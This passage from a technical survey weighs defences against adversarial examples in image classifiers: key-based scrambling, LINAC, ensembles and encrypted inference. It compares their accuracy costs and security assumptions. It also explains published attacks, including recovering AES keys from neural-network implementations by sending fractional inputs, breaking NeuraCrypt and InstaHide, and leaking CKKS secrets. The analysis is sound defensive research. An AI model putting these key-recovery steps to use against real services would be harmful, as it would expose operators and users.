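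For keyed classifiers, the chance p that an untested input succeeds varies widely. When Tanaka and colleagues attacked a pixel-shuffling model using a surrogate with a different key, the success rate ranged from 0.27% to 25.84% depending on the attack method. If the defender catches half of all failures and tries are independent, an attacker who cannot test inputs first has about a 0.5% to 41% chance of succeeding before being caught. But when MaungMaung and colleagues attacked their LoRA-trained models that used large blocks, a surrogate with a guessed key fooled them on nearly every image, which would leave an attacker almost no reason to test inputs first.

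Defences that monitor queries have the same gap. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes watching the sequence of queries for signs of an attack, but acknowledges that this cannot stop an attacker who sends no queries before the final input. The paper therefore combines its detector with a separate defence against transfer attacks, which a key-based defence also needs. Preventing attackers from testing their inputs makes an unreliable attack slower and riskier, but an attack that already transfers well can succeed on its first try.

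## How much accuracy is lost

A defence can lower a classifier's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on ordinary inputs. This loss is the difference in clean accuracy between the defended classifier and an undefended one of the same design. It is separate from the drop between clean and robust accuracy, which comes from the attacks that researchers tried. A better attack might cause a further drop, which nobody can measure in advance.

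Block-wise pixel shuffling on CIFAR-10 shows all of these losses. An undefended 18-layer network labels 95.45% of test images correctly. AprilPyone and Kiya's first shuffled version labels 91.55% correctly, about 3.9 points fewer, though the two figures come from different papers with slightly different training. The most damaging attack AprilPyone and Kiya ran at 8/255 lowered accuracy by another 2.4 points, to 89.17%. But when Rusu and colleagues attacked a larger network with the same defence by learning a substitute for the secret shuffle, its accuracy fell to zero.

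### What scrambling costs

In the follow-up study, AprilPyone and Kiya trained the same network with and without each transformation. The table gives the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Block size | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.78 |
| 4 × 4 | 3.61 | 2.04 | 3.15 |
| 8 × 8 | 10.33 | 3.91 | 3.46 |
| 16 × 16 | 19.23 | 2.77 | 4.07 |
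| Whole image | 30.29 | – | – |

Shuffling pixels within larger blocks moves them further from their neighbours, so accuracy falls quickly as block size increases. Bit flipping and FFX change pixel values but leave the pixels in place, and block size affects accuracy much less. Bit flipping in 2 × 2 blocks lost the least accuracy, almost none, but it was less safe than some other settings, with two of the black-box attacks succeeding against it slightly more than 10% of the time.

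On ImageNet, where the undefended accuracy is 73.70%, encryption with 4 × 4 blocks lowered accuracy by only 1.29 points for pixel shuffling, 1.07 for bit flipping and 1.52 for FFX. Image size may explain the difference from CIFAR-10, since a 4 × 4 block spans an eighth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only about a fiftieth of a typical ImageNet input. Another possible reason is that AprilPyone and Kiya started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

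A better network can nearly eliminate the loss. Rusu and colleagues trained a much larger one, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 images with 4 × 4 pixel shuffling and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The network reached 97.03% clean accuracy, about the same as an undefended network trained in the same way. However, they also reduced this network's robust accuracy to zero, so a small loss of clean accuracy doesn't indicate how well a key protects.

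For pre-trained networks, the loss depends on how much the operator retrains. MaungMaung and colleagues started from a vision transformer with 85.10% accuracy on ImageNet. Retraining all of it on shuffled images lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points with 4 × 4 blocks and 3.1 with 16 × 16 blocks. Retraining with LoRA lowered it by 4.0 and 5.4 points, respectively. Their earlier ConvMixer, whose main body stayed frozen, lost 8.2 points.

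A network can also label a whole image correctly after much of the detail is lost. *Beyond Classification* trained networks on photographs of animals in 15 classes, where a network scored 87.00% on undistorted images and guessing would score 6.67%. After a very heavy blur, accuracy was still 57.10%. When the order of all the pixels in each image was discarded, it was 27.75%, presumably because some animals can be recognised by colour alone. The networks also had to estimate how far one copy of a picture was rotated relative to another. Some transformations with similar classification accuracy gave very different results on this task. The small losses above may therefore understate what a self-driving car would lose, since it has to locate a pedestrian as well as recognise one.

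### What LINAC and ensembles cost

LINAC, the defence by Rusu and colleagues that fits a small network to each image, correctly labels 93.08% of clean CIFAR-10 images. A version that reconstructs images precisely reaches 96.91%, which they describe as virtually the same as an undefended network. LINAC therefore loses about 3.8 percentage points of accuracy.

Stopping the fitting early causes the loss because it also discards detail that the classifier needs. Rusu and colleagues varied the number of passes through each image and tested each setting against adversarial examples computed on an adversarially trained network.

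| Passes through the image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under this attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.74% | 49.01% |
| 10 | 93.08% | 44.06% |
| 20 | 95.41% | 38.56% |
| 50 | 95.87% | 35.90% |

LINAC's developers chose ten passes to keep the computation manageable and to match the 93% clean accuracy of the best adversarially trained classifiers of the time. A better compromise may be available, because using three hidden layers in the small network instead of five raised clean accuracy to 95.21% and accuracy under the same attack slightly, to 44.57%. Fitting the small network takes about as much computation as running the large classifier, so LINAC roughly doubles the computation for each answer, while block scrambling adds almost none.

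In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, a single key lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points, and a random ensemble of four keyed models lowered it by only 0.8. The ensemble needs much more computation, because the operator has to train four models and run all of them on every image. The ImageNet ensemble scored 79.75%, but the paper reports no accuracy for an undefended model. MaungMaung and colleagues' undefended transformer, which has the same patch size, scored 85.10%, so the loss could be around five points.

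### What obfuscation costs

Di Crescenzo and colleagues describe their 2021 image classifier as "significantly better" than random guessing and "not much worse" than stronger methods such as k-nearest neighbour. Random guessing is easy to beat, since it is right only 10% of the time when there are ten equally common classes. How good the comparison with k-nearest neighbour makes the classifier look depends on the images. Chou, Beal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Faster CryptoNets* that k-nearest neighbour does well on handwritten digits, but that convolutional networks are notably better on the photographs in CIFAR-10. A classifier slightly worse than k-nearest neighbour could therefore be quite useful for reading digits but poor at recognising photographs.

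This accuracy is lost because the designer can only use models that someone knows how to obfuscate efficiently, not because of the encryption itself. A range test needs only a handful of comparisons, but to classify one CIFAR-10 image, a plain k-nearest-neighbour program compares the image's 3,072 numbers with those of each of 50,000 training images, which takes about 154 million subtractions, and then ranks the distances. A protected version would have to hide all of this computation.

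### What encrypted arithmetic costs

Homomorphic inference also restricts the choice of model, because the designer has to replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials. For ReLU, Chou and colleagues use:

0.125x² + 0.5x + 0.25

| x | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Polynomial | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 4.25 | 17.75 |

Between −4 and 4, the polynomial is never off by more than 0.25, but the error grows quickly outside that range. On MNIST, the replacement lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 99.13% to 99.09%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a network with eight convolutional layers fell from 86.76% to 75.99%. Its accuracy on the training images also fell, from 93.10% to 77.95%, so the network had difficulty fitting the training data rather than overfitting it.

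A polynomial of higher degree follows ReLU more closely but needs more multiplications in a row. Squaring x takes one, while a polynomial of degree 59 takes at least six. A ciphertext allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must stop or use bootstrapping, a slow procedure that allows more without decrypting the data. *NPUFHE* (Changke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a degree-59 polynomial in ResNet-20, a small network often used on CIFAR-10, and had to bootstrap 19 times for each image. The encrypted network's accuracy was 92.21%, compared with 92.41% without encryption.

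Better training has made low-degree polynomials more competitive. *PAPER* (2025) avoids bootstrapping and reports CIFAR-10 accuracy between 1.1% below and 0.3% above that of ReLU networks. *PRISM* (2025) reaches 94.4% with a degree-4 polynomial, also without bootstrapping. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) found that networks kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10 across polynomial degrees, but that deeper convolutional networks still lost noticeably more accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes.

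Other parts of a network may have to change too. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring numbers, requires comparisons. In an ImageNet network, *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) replaces it with average pooling, which needs only additions and a multiplication by a constant.

Precision is usually a smaller problem. The encryption stores each number with a limited number of bits, and using more bits may require larger, slower ciphertexts. In *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision* (2026), encryption lowered accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from 56.12% to 54.1%. Doubling the ciphertext size to fit more bits increased the running time in proportion but left accuracy about the same. The network's low accuracy before encryption is a much bigger problem than the two points lost to encryption.

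*PRICE* (2026) avoids most of these limits by processing the image on a nearby device first and encrypting only the final classification step in the cloud. The encrypted and unencrypted versions had identical accuracy on all five datasets, including ImageNet. The largest relative error in any score was about 0.03%, too small to change a label. But the user has to trust the nearby device with a readable image.

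Two other projects report accuracy and timing for complete encrypted networks. *FHEON* (2025) is a framework for building them, and *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) speeds them up by processing images in batches. The times below come from different hardware, so they show the general range but don't establish which method is fastest.

| System | Network | Accuracy in the clear | Accuracy when encrypted | Time per image |
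|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FHEON* | ResNet-20 | 92.8% | 92.2% | 403 s |
| *FHEON* | ResNet-34 | 76.5% | 74.4% | 1,594 s |
| *PRISM* | Convolutional network | – | 94.4% | 2.42 s |
| *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* | ResNet-20 | 92.8% | 92.2% | 8.35 s, in a batch of 256 |
| Changke and colleagues, ordinary processor | ResNet-20 | 92.41% | 92.21% | 810.70 s |
| Changke and colleagues, AI accelerator chip | ResNet-20 | 92.41% | 92.21% | 9.87 s |

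*FHEON* tested its encrypted ResNet-34 on only 210 images, so chance could account for the whole 2.1-point difference. At the batch rate of 8.35 seconds per image, 256 images take about 36 minutes, and no results are available until the whole batch finishes. That delay might be acceptable for a hospital with a backlog of scans, but not for a visitor waiting at a gate.

For a given network, encryption now lowers accuracy by between a few tenths of a percentage point and about two points. The larger loss comes from having to use a small network. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's 2026 benchmark scores 99.5%, about seven points higher than the encrypted ResNet-20. The encrypted network also still takes seconds, while an ordinary network takes milliseconds.

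### Compared with adversarial training

In 2020, key-based defences had a large lead over adversarial training in clean accuracy. AprilPyone and Kiya reported 93.41% for their bit-flipping defence, compared with 83.80% for a fast form of adversarial training. Adversarial training has since caught up, and the best model in Bunzel's 2026 benchmark has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% robust accuracy. In early 2024, the leading model had a robust accuracy of 71.07% at 8/255.

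Differences in network size confound many of these comparisons. WideResNet-70-16 allows a fairer one because different groups have trained it with different defences. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Defence on WideResNet-70-16 | Clean accuracy | Lowest robust accuracy reported | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 97% | About 0% | Nothing |
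| 4 × 4 pixel shuffling | 97.03% | 0.00% | The key |
| LINAC | 93.08% | 35.32% | The key |
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.69% | Nothing |

LINAC loses about as much clean accuracy as adversarial training does and achieves half the robust accuracy, even though its attacker knows less. The training data and the attacks were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

The ImageNet results look better for keys. At 4/255, MaungMaung and colleagues' fully retrained transformer scored 83.40% on clean images and 78.76% under attacks computed on the public model. The random ensemble scored 79.75% and 66.33%. The best adversarially trained model in their 2023 and 2024 comparisons scored 78.92% and 59.56%. MaungMaung and colleagues call such a comparison unfair because only their defence has a secret key. The keyed results do not include an attack with a learned substitute.

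### When the loss is worth accepting

Whether a defence improves accuracy overall depends on how many inputs attackers have altered. Let s be that share, L the clean accuracy lost and G the robust accuracy gained. The defence breaks even when its losses on ordinary inputs equal its gains on attacked ones:

(1 − s)L = sG, which gives s = L / (L + G).

If the defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 3.5 points and raises accuracy on attacks by 50, it breaks even when 3.5/53.5, or about 6.5%, of inputs are attacks. Out of 1,000 inputs, that would be 65 attacks. The defence would get about 33 more of those right and about 33 more of the other 935 inputs wrong.

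The table shows the same calculation with measured values. The calculation assumes that an undefended network misclassifies every attacked input, which is close to what the studies found.

| Defence and attack | Clean loss | Robust gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling on CIFAR-10, original tests | 3.9 | 89.2 | 4.2% |
| The same, if a learned substitute removes all protection | 3.9 | 0 | Never |
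| Keyed transformer on ImageNet, attack from the public model | 1.7 | 78.8 | 2.1% |
| LINAC, attack from one undefended network | 3.8 | 81.9 | 4.5% |
| LINAC, attack with a learned substitute | 3.8 | 35.3 | 9.8% |
| Random ensemble of four on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.8 | 76.3 | 1.1% |
| The same, if averaging cancels the randomness | 0.8 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-70-16 | 3.7 | 70.7 | 4.9% |

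Homomorphic encryption never breaks even on this measure because its robust gain is zero.

At most services, attackers probably alter a much smaller share of inputs than these. If they alter less than about 3.4%, a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by 3.5 points can't raise overall accuracy, even with an impossible gain of 100 points on altered ones. But this calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is wrong for many of the systems that need a defence. If a successful attack does c times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share becomes L/(L + cG). With c = 100, the 6.5% in the first example falls to 0.07%. A bank that checks faces might therefore want a defence even if attacks are rare, though a company that sorts holiday photographs might reasonably do without one.

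The robust gain is the least reliable number in the calculation, because a better attack can shrink it. For keyed defences, the first estimate has often been far too high, as the paired rows for pixel shuffling and LINAC show. A better attack can also shrink the gain from adversarial training, but there the attacker already has full information about the model, so the gain can't shrink because someone later learns about a hidden key.

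Many of the tests also give the attacker the undefended network's weights but withhold the keyed network's key. Part of the gain in robustness may therefore come from withholding information, which an operator could do with an ordinary network without losing clean accuracy. The Square attack allows a more even comparison because it needs neither weights nor keys. In the CIFAR-10 ensemble study, the undefended transformer and the single keyed one both scored below 1% against Square, so the key lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness to that attack.

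## What the security claims assume

A robust accuracy figure or a security proof holds only under certain assumptions. Some are computational, meaning that a problem such as reading AES ciphertext without the key takes too long to solve. Others concern deployment, such as who holds the key, who chooses the inputs and how many answers an attacker can collect. Cryptographers anywhere can test a computational assumption by trying to solve the problem, but a deployment assumption may be true at one hospital and false at another.

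| Construction | What must be hard | What must hold in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Block-wise scrambling | Finding a useful gradient without the key | The key and the weights stay secret, and the attacker gets no answers computed with the right key |
| Random ensemble of scrambled models | Finding a change that fools several keyed models | Most of the keys stay secret, and the attacker can make few queries |
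| LINAC | Imitating the secret transformation closely | The key stays secret, and the attacker gets no answers computed with it |
| Ensemble with hidden coin tosses | Finding a change that fools one random network almost every time | The random bits stay secret, and the attacker cannot test the final input |
| Encrypted-input obfuscation | Breaking symmetric encryption | Only the publisher and the sensor have the key, and nobody tampers with what the sensor measures |
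| Homomorphic inference (privacy only) | Learning with errors, a lattice problem | The client keeps the secret key and does not share exact decrypted scores |
| Noise added to encrypted scores | Nothing beyond homomorphic inference | The attacker can make few queries |
| Inputs that carry signatures | Forging a digital signature | The attacker can change only a limited number of bits |
| Cipher built into a neural network | Breaking the cipher | The attacker cannot see the weights, and the network copes with inputs that are not bits |
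| Transferable attack on a theoretical task | Breaking public-key encryption | Natural inputs already contain ciphertexts that the defender cannot read |

In the last row the encryption protects the attacker, so a break would help the defender.

The methods in the first four rows do not rely on any standard cryptographic problem. Block-wise scrambling is the easiest of these to mistake for real encryption, because it uses a key and, in one version, a cipher.

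### Why scrambling lacks the security of a cipher

In *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) put AES and RSA in a class with "provable security", although AES has no such proof and people trust it because decades of attacks have failed. They put scrambling in a separate class, perceptual encryption, which gives up some security so that software can still compress or classify the images.

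Classification remains possible because much of the original structure survives. If Q is the matrix that shuffles the pixels of two images x and y, then

‖Qx − Qy‖ = ‖x − y‖.

Inverting the brightness also preserves distances, since (255 − a) − (255 − b) = b − a. Kiya and colleagues tested a conventional classifier on 2,432 photographs of 38 people and found that scrambling did not affect its performance. That is useful for a cloud service, but anyone who obtains the scrambled photographs can use the same distances to guess which ones show the same person. A semantically secure cipher would not even reveal whether two ciphertexts contained the same photograph.

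Encryption preserves the distance between two images only if both are encrypted with the same key. Kiya and colleagues note that block-wise encryption can resist known-plaintext attacks, in which the attacker has some original images and their encrypted versions, if each image has its own key. A keyed classifier can't use a different key for each image, because its network was trained on images encrypted with one particular key.

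The same key shuffles every block in an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 64 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, and each block has 48 positions, three colour values per pixel. Each position therefore has a list of 64 values, one from each block. Shuffling moves these lists to new positions without changing them. An attacker who has one photograph and its scrambled version can usually match all 48 lists and recover the key, despite the 1.2 × 10⁶¹ possible shuffles. The protection therefore depends on nobody outside the system seeing a scrambled image whose original they know.

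AprilPyone and Kiya also leave every block in its original place to preserve accuracy. Shuffling pixels within a block doesn't change the block's average brightness, so anyone without the key can still get a 56 × 56 grey thumbnail of a scrambled 224 × 224 photograph by averaging each block.

The FFX version contains a cipher, but its fixed look-up table always turns equal brightness values into equal outputs. Replacing FFX with AES would change the table's entries, but equal values would still produce equal outputs.

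Some privacy schemes also shuffle the blocks. In their 2022 overview, Kiya and colleagues rated two such schemes as robust against three attacks that had recovered visual information from other scrambled images. MaungMaung and Kiya later recovered visual features despite the shuffling, in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2023). Their attacker knows the algorithm and has similar photographs, but lacks the key. The attacker scrambles these photographs under random keys and trains an image generator to produce plausible originals.

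MaungMaung and Kiya explain why the wrong keys are good enough for training. They measured the similarity of scrambled images with CLIP, a network that compares image content, and found that versions of one image scrambled with different keys often scored above 0.9. These scores are weak evidence of a leak, since CLIP might rate all scrambled images as similar, but the reconstructions are stronger evidence.

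These reconstructions have limits. *StyleGAN Encoder-Based Attack for Block Scrambled Face Images* (2022) reports that an earlier form of the attack recovered features such as hair colour and glasses but could not reproduce the same face. That version also failed when the encryption included pixel shuffling, which is the basis of many key-based defences.

Structure that survives encryption matters to a key-based defence because it makes the keyed step easier to approximate with a learned substitute. A privacy leak does not by itself cause a wrong label.

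### InstaHide and NeuraCrypt

Two schemes for hiding private training images show how attackers can exploit such structure. Their failures concern privacy, not misclassification.

InstaHide blends two private images with several public ones and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. A CIFAR-sized image has 2³⁰⁷² possible patterns of signs, but Carlini and colleagues removed the effect of the flips by taking absolute values. They then trained a network to recognise when two blends shared a private image. Each private image appeared in many blends, so they could group the blends that shared one and solve approximate linear equations to recover the original. Blending more images made the attack stronger.

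*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a keyed scheme that would let hospitals publish encoded X-rays for others to train on. The scheme passes each patch of an image through a small network with secret random weights, adds a code for the patch's position and shuffles the patches differently for every image. Yala and colleagues found that an attacker who had original images matched with their encodings could break it.

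Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, broke it without being given the matches. Their attacker had a set of original images and a set of encodings, and had to work out which belonged together. The attack went as follows:

1. They trained networks on patches encoded under random keys to judge whether an original patch and an encoded patch matched. This was right at most 80% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.
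2. They combined the results for all the patches in an image, which raised the accuracy to more than 95%. Even a 99% accurate test would produce about 100 false matches for each true one among 10,000 images, so only a small share of the matches were right.
3. The position codes showed through the encoding, so they could work out how NeuraCrypt had shuffled the patches. With the patches back in order, they could compare the images again more accurately.
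4. They repeated these steps until every match was correct.

On the designers' public challenge, the attack matched all 14,643 chest X-rays to their encodings in under six hours on one machine. It can also recover the secret network. Each pair of an image and its encoding supplies about half a million numbers, so 60 pairs are enough to determine the network's roughly 30 million weights.

NeuraCrypt's designers replied that a real attacker would not have the original images, and that nobody had solved their more realistic challenge, in which the attacker has only similar images. Carlini and colleagues agreed that their attack does not work on encodings alone. But they pointed out that a patient could get a copy of their own hospital scan, and that a published dataset has to stay private even against attacks invented years later. The second argument applies less to a key-based defence, because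 an operator can withdraw a broken classifier.

NeuraCrypt's ideal encoder would replace each image with a random one of the same class. Carlini and colleagues also proved that anyone who can use such an encoder, together with a learner that does better than chance on its output, can build a nearly perfect classifier from two labelled examples. The encoder must therefore already contain the classification that the network was supposed to learn.

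### Ciphers inside a neural network

A designer could avoid weak scrambling by using a standard cipher and building the decryption into the classifier's first layers. The classifier could then run entirely on a chip made for neural networks. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, show that this creates a new weakness. (An earlier version of the work featured in Schneier on Security's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (2025).)

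Ciphers work on bits, but neural networks accept any real number. Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on the same work, uses a simple network to show why this matters. Suppose the network should return 1 for one secret password and 0 for everything else. For the three-bit password 101, it can compute

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

An attacker who can send only bits has to try passwords one at a time, but one who can send real numbers can test each bit separately by setting every input to 0.5 and then raising one of them by 3. Raising x₁ or x₃ gives an output of 2.5, so those bits are 1, while raising x₂ gives 0, so that bit is 0. For a 128-bit password, this takes 128 queries instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

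AES begins by combining each input bit x with a key bit k using XOR, which gives 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A network can compute this as

ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x).

The formula is correct for bits, but the attacker can submit 0.1 and −0.1 instead.

| Input | Result if the key bit is 0 | Result if the key bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

If the key bit is 0, the rest of the network receives the same number both times, so the final outputs match. If the bit is 1, the outputs will usually differ. The attacker can learn the key one bit at a time this way.

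Restricting inputs to the range from 0 to 1 blocks this attack but not a related one. After the XOR, AES passes each group of eight bits through a fixed substitution table. In the networks that Shamir describes, small input changes leave an output bit of 0 alone but move an output bit of 1. All eight output bits stay still only if they are all 0, which happens only when the table receives 01010010. If the attacker finds that the output stays still around the input 11000011, the key byte must be

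11000011 XOR 01010010 = 10010001.

Each of the 16 key bytes has 256 possible values, so the attacker has to check at most 4,096. Gerault and colleagues tested their attack on full AES-128, and it succeeded every time. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, also reports complete success over 1,000 random keys, for all three standard AES key lengths.

The repair by Gerault and colleagues first rounds the inputs. Values below ⅓ become 0, values above ⅔ become 1, and values in between may remain fractions. The network also computes a mask that is 0 if every input is a bit and at least 1 if any input is in that middle range. It then subtracts the mask from each output and replaces negative results with 0, which hides everything the cipher computes from a fractional input.

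Between these cases the output changes gradually. Suppose all the inputs are bits except one, which is 0.2. The network rounds it to 0, and the mask is 0.6. If the cipher's correct output bit is 1, the network returns 0.4. The attacker could have calculated this from the network's answer with that input set to 0, so the query reveals nothing more about the key. Gerault and colleagues prove this for any cryptographic function, and the repair adds only a few layers.

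However, the proof assumes exact real numbers, while computers store a limited number of digits. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) recovered the first-round key of a protected AES-128 network, which is the whole key, with 128 queries. Their attack relies on an input value that the repair fails to round to a bit, and such a value exists in all four number formats they tested.

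The rounding step computes 3 × [ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔)], which should equal 1 for any large x. But if x is so large that the computer can store only multiples of ¼ near it, x − ⅓ rounds to x − ¼ and x − ⅔ rounds to x − ¾. The step then outputs 1.5 instead of a bit.

Kim and Lee block their attack by forcing inputs into the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding. They also recovered the second-round key of an unprotected AES-256 network, using about 2³⁹ queries, and wrote that earlier attacks reached only the first-round key. The claim about earlier attacks conflicts with Kim's report of full key recovery for the longer keys, possibly because Kim assumes more access to the network. It is still unknown whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure on real hardware.

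All these attacks require the attacker to send fractional inputs. A service that accepts ordinary files and converts them to bits itself would not allow this, but someone who can feed numbers directly into the network could send them. An attacker who has the key can encrypt any image and search for adversarial examples through queries.

### Encryption and authentication

Encryption hides a message, while authentication lets the receiver check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. A classifier that accepts encrypted inputs may lack authentication. If it uses public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt an adversarial image and submit it. With symmetric encryption, an attacker may be able to alter a ciphertext without knowing the key.

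Perceptual encryption makes it particularly easy to alter an image after it has been scrambled. Users can still decrypt a scrambled image after noise has changed it, which Kiya and colleagues list as an advantage. But an attacker who has the network's weights and can intercept a scrambled image does not need the key, because they can calculate a gradient directly on the scrambled pixels. Under pixel shuffling, a change of 8/255 to the scrambled image is also a change of 8/255 to the original.

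The usual remedy is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ. A digital signature also detects changes, but doesn't require the receiver to hold a secret key. The sender should also include a timestamp or counter so that an attacker can't resubmit an old image with its valid tag.

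Attackers can also use fractional inputs against a neural network that checks signatures. Shamir points out that there is no secret key to steal, but an attacker only needs to find some list of real numbers that the network accepts as a signature. The same repair can make the network reject inputs in the middle range. In exact arithmetic, any successful forgery then yields an ordinary forgery made of bits, which the signature scheme already rules out.

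Authentication shows that an image came from a particular camera, but the camera will also sign an image of a road sign that an attacker has physically altered.

### Storing and changing the key

If users supply the key with each request, everyone who uses the same model needs the same key, and any of them could leak it. Avoiding this shared key requires that each user has their own key and model.

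If the provider stores the key, employees and intruders may be able to access it. They could also reconstruct it from a saved copy of the scrambled training set, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are public and matching one scrambled image to its original is usually enough. The weights need protection too, since an attacker who has them can train a substitute for the step that uses the key.

AprilPyone and Kiya would replace a leaked key by retraining the model. Fully retraining MaungMaung and colleagues' transformer takes 60 processor-hours per key. Changing the keys of 1,000 devices every month would therefore take 720,000 processor-hours a year, enough to keep 82 processors running continuously. Reordering the columns of the patch embedding instead would take much less computation, but every old adversarial example would still work.

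Even after full retraining, the new model may share weaknesses with the old one. An operator who changes keys should test whether adversarial examples for the old model also fool the new one, especially examples computed on the public model it started from.

The other constructions make changing keys easier. A client of a homomorphic service can generate new keys without the company retraining its classifier. A publisher of an obfuscated program can obfuscate the same classifier again with a new key, but the sensor must receive that key securely. In a network with a built-in cipher, the key is a set of weights that the operator can replace directly.

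### What the lattice schemes depend on

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Learning with errors is a lattice problem because solving its slightly wrong equations means finding the grid point nearest a given position.

RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so a faster factoring method would weaken it without making learning with errors easier to solve. The attacks on InstaHide, NeuraCrypt and AES networks do not solve a lattice problem, so they do not show that any homomorphic encryption parameters are unsafe.

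An attack on learning with errors could affect only some parameter choices. The main parameters are the length of the secret list, the amount of noise, and the modulus, which is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around to 0. Without noise, anyone could find the secret with ordinary algebra. Multiplying ciphertexts makes the noise grow, so a deeper network needs a larger modulus to leave room for it. A larger modulus relative to the starting noise makes the problem easier to solve, so the designer has to compensate with a longer secret, which slows the computation.

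Security also depends on how the secret is chosen. A secret with 1,024 entries, each 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values, but only about 2⁷⁸ if exactly ten entries are 1. Designers sometimes use such sparse secrets to speed up computation. An attack that worked only on sparse secrets would not threaten a service that used dense ones.

A break of lattice encryption at the parameters a service uses would expose its clients' images, but it would not change which images fool the classifier. Gluch and colleagues' public-key version of the transferable attack could still work after such a break, because it can use any secure public-key scheme.

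The CKKS scheme can also leak its key without anyone solving the lattice problem. In simplified form, a ciphertext is a pair (a, b) with

b = v − a·s,

where s is the secret and v is the message plus noise. Decryption adds a·s to b and returns v, including the noise. Suppose a client tells the server the exact value of v, perhaps when reporting a suspicious score. The server already has a and b, so it can calculate a·s = v − b, an equation with no noise in it. If a is 31, b is 195 and v is 412, then 31s = 217 and s is 7. A real secret is a long list, but enough such equations reveal it. A client can avoid giving the server these equations by reporting only the label, or by adding fresh noise to the scores before sharing them.
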